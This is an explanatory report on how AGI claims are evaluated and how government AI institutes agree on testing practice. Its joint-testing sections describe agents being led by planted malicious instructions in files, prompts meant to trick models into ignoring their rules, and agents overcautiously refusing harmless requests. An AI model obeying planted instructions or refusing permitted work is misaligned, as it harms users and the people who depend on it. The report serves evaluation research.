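Researchers can also study a model's internal workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach, called interpretability, as a way to find out what information a model represents and how the model uses it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out on Daily Nous that researchers can test explanations of how a model works by changing its internal activity. Suppose a model seems to add 27 and 35 by carrying a one. If that explanation is right, suppressing the activity that seems to represent the carried digit should change the answer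 from 62 to 52.

This is better evidence than asking the model to explain itself, since its written reasoning may not reflect what it did. But it can't yet establish that a system is generally intelligent. Block admitted he could say little about what kind of processing intelligence requires, only that looking up every reply isn't enough. Researchers can therefore rule out particular shortcuts more easily than they can show that a system without them uses the kind of processing intelligence requires.

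### Why failure on an easy task still counts

AI Evaluation Digest reports that Shane Legg thinks a system that far exceeds people on some measures shouldn't necessarily count as AGI if it still fails at seemingly trivial tasks. Solving hard problems, such as research problems, is evidence that a system is capable, but it doesn't show that the system's abilities are general.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, which they call "strange intelligence". If they are right, we can't infer success on easy tasks from success on hard ones. One commenter on Leiter Reports described models that could draw a possum well but put the labels for its body parts in the wrong places. Another commenter thought this was probably an engineering problem that would soon disappear.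 Even if it has disappeared, the example shows why evaluators have to test skills that seem too basic to mention.

Easy failures also matter in long jobs, where small errors add up unless the system notices and corrects them.

A single slip proves little, because people make silly mistakes too. A failure should count if it happens repeatedly, affects a range of similar tasks and isn't due to the interface or unclear instructions. It is then direct evidence against the claim that the system matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. It doesn't count against the system's ability to do mathematics, and it needn't show that the system is unintelligent.

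### Facts and definitions

Some of the disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted the same test results, because they require different things of AGI:

| Requirement | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong performance in many areas | Necessary | Necessary, but not sufficient |
| Pursuing goals autonomously | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Reliability | Some errors are acceptable | Must be robust, including on unfamiliar tasks |

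Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they are defending the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. That definition supports their requirement that a system succeed in many environments, but gives less support to their requirement that it be autonomous. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the rewards, so an agent can score highly without choosing its own goals.

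Chen and colleagues also have a problem with definitions. According to Daily Nous, they start from the common idea that AGI can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. In a comment there, the philosopher Daniel Story objects that they then call the requirement to control a body biased towards humans. Their own definition seems to include controlling a body if that is a cognitive task, and if it isn't, they need to explain where the boundary lies.

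Better experiments can't settle what "AGI" means. Goldfeder and co-authors (2026) say that neither industry nor academia agrees on a definition, and they would rather aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to psychologists' research on it, although psychologists already had a definition. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is one attempt to use this research, but anyone who rejects the score's definition of AGI can also reject its results.

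The factual disagreement is about how well current systems cope with unfamiliar tasks, uncertain evidence and long projects. Chen and colleagues think models already have flexible, general competence, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues think they are still brittle outside familiar tests. Both sides could compare these views by agreeing on the tools and help a particular system may use, predicting how it will do on a varied set of new tasks, and then running the test. They would not need to agree on whether to call the system AGI.

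## Which evaluation practices have institutions agreed on?

Government institutes in ten jurisdictions now agree on much of how to run and report an evaluation. They have not agreed on a measure of general intelligence, and have mostly not tried to. They need results that another institute can repeat and that are relevant to a particular risk or use.

### The International Network

Most of this agreement comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They adopted the new name in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the UK became coordinator.

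The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the global AI safety network's change of name as a stronger focus on the science of measurement. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, pointed out that the new name omits "safety". The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their names.

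Members can agree on how to report a margin of error even though they have different reasons for taking part. The UK government emphasises public trust in AI, which it considers vital to adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among the US aims.

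### One model, three scores

In late 2024 the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran the same public benchmarks on the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, to compare their methods. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's.

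All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore had even used the same examples. The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference in scores to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. After they aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

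They also used SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about a passage. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that always answers will make things up. Here the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
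| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

Debugging couldn't fix this gap as it could the one on GSM8K, where the institutes had meant to do the same thing. The US score is closer to what the model can do after someone has worked on the prompt, and the UK score is closer to what it does with a plain request. The institutes concluded that reporting results for several ways of prompting describes a model better than any one score. This is also a reason to ignore a lead of a point or two when different testers produced the scores.

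### Testing in other languages

In February 2025 the network tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open models in ten languages. Members translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10–15%.

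However, translating a test may change it slightly. English names left in a prompt produced a mixture of two languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite, so the form of a refusal varies by language. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but concede that this makes it hard to keep the prompts equivalent.

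### Testing agents

The network ran its largest test, of AI agents, in 2025. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing malicious instructions. Still others were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password.

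The models passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Even the highest agent pass rates were below those for the weakest category in the earlier conversational test. The comparison is rough because the models and topics were different, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model safe in conversation will be safe as an agent.

The pass rate also measured more than safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and on the easily mishandled tasks it failed if it couldn't get the tools to work. Technical failures occurred in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent. Seah and colleagues recommend adding measures that distinguish safety failures from technical ones and reporting a separate pass rate for each type of task.

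Two other language models also judged the agents' behaviour. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that these judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partly complying, while some of the model judges passed it.

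The annotators also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. More careful testing can't settle that, because they had different ideas of what "safe" means.

In a separate part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They ran each puzzle ten times and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, which somewhat surprised them after their experience in 2024. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance and hardly affected the other's, though the full report and the summary differ on which model got worse. One model reached its text limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit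 hardly helped.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect, since both models did much worse on Cybench. How evaluators count repeated attempts can matter just as much. On about half of the Intercode puzzles, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, evaluators could report its average success rate, which is 30%, or its chance of solving the puzzle at least once in ten attempts, which is 97%. The 97% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 30% figure to a company that needs the job done the first time.

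### The eight points of consensus

At the San Diego workshops, members discussed these problems with researchers and companies. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which they agreed:

1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it, and say so in their report.
2. They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
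3. They should match the test conditions to the purpose, which may be to find the model's best performance or its performance in expected use.
4. They should check the quality of the design and results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately, including what they did to bring out the model's abilities.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
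7. They should take steps to make results robust and generalisable, such as estimating uncertainty and imitating real conditions of use.
8. They should consider performance in different languages and cultures.

NIST calls this a "preliminary consensus". Most of the points concern care and openness and leave the difficult choices to the evaluator. For example, both sides in the argument over GPT-6 Astra's harness could claim to follow the third point, because they wanted the score for different purposes.

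The members also recorded five open questions:

- Should an evaluation start from a "risk model", a theory of how the characteristic it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators prioritise when money, people and time are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should they test whole AI systems and not just models?

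UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that member institutes have since proposed to three of these. France's institute would first ask which decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those reveal something. Canada's favours as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. Singapore's recommends testing a whole system in a realistic environment and measuring both the outcome and how the system reaches it.

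### From consensus to guidance

The network completed its first detailed guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside organisations that test models using existing benchmarks and automatic scoring. It tells them to define precisely, in advance, the "measurement construct", which is the specific concept or capability they want to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The definition limits what evaluators can claim, so a good score on those questions would not justify claiming that the model can do science.

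The guidance also states that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way but needn't always prompt the models in the same way, because a prompt, like a harness, may suit one model better than another.

Evaluators who adjust prompts have to avoid tuning them to the questions they will report results on. The guidance suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though the tuning share can be smaller when there are plenty of questions. Testing on fewer questions makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the final test uses 250 of them, the standard error of an 80% score doubles from about 1.3 percentage points to 2.5.

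The guidance warns that automatic scoring can change what people measure, because it favours abilities that machines can score easily. It therefore recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements.

It does not cover how to build new evaluations, interpret results or test agents, although it says many of its practices apply to agents too. The network plans to give particular attention to agents next. Leaving out interpretation makes agreement much easier, because most disputes about general intelligence are about what a score means.

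Sound evaluation procedures matter more when regulators have legal powers over models. According to The Next Web, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

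### The OECD's scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to agree on what to measure. In June 2025 it released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which describe AI on nine scales based on human abilities. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years. Another 25 researchers then reviewed them.

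Each scale has five levels. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes AI that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Few areas have tests that give comparable results for people and machines, so the experts used whatever tests, competitions and studies existed, and their own judgement for the rest. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives their ratings of the best systems in November 2024:

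| Scale | Level | Examples of leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models; social robots such as Sony's Aibo |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised planning programs |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a program for board games |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
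| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, and the OECD admits this is partly because of how it built the scales. The experts placed what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what it had not yet achieved at the upper levels. A rating of 3 for both vision and language therefore doesn't mean that AI is equally close to human ability in both.

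Peer reviewers identified other weaknesses. Social interaction and creativity have almost no formal tests, some of the abilities overlap, and some scales compare AI with average people while others compare it with experts. The scales are also inconsistent about how hard it will be to stop language models inventing facts. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory puts this at level 5, but the scale for metacognition puts the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3.

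The rule for awarding a level is also unclear. One chapter requires AI to do everything described up to that level, while the other requires only most of it. Language models were placed at level 3 for language under the looser rule, despite poor analytical reasoning and a tendency to invent facts.

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But each rating describes whichever system performs best on that scale, and no system in the table leads on all nine. To measure generality, the OECD would have to rate a single system on every scale.

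The ratings are also old. The experts thought that language models, including an early version of o1, were too brittle for level 3 in problem solving, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, promised an update in early 2026, but no new ratings are known.

The OECD (2026) has used the indicators to compare what AI can do with what occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs have the smallest total gap between the two, and that the OECD does not offer this as a forecast of job losses. Any such total raises the weighting problem again, because someone has to decide how much each scale counts.

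### Agreement without a common quantity

The network's eight points don't cover how to combine results from different tasks or how much weight to give each task. A government doesn't need such rules to find out whether a new model is better at hacking than the last one. It can run the same puzzles under the same conditions on both models and report the difference with its uncertainty. In effect, the institutes design tests for particular purposes, as Bieger and colleagues recommended.

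Two institutes could therefore follow all eight points and still disagree about which of two models reasons better, if one institute tests mathematics and the other tests planning. Clear reports would at least let readers see why. But a government could not learn from either result how the models will handle work that nobody has tested, which workshop participants hoped a measure of generality would help to predict.
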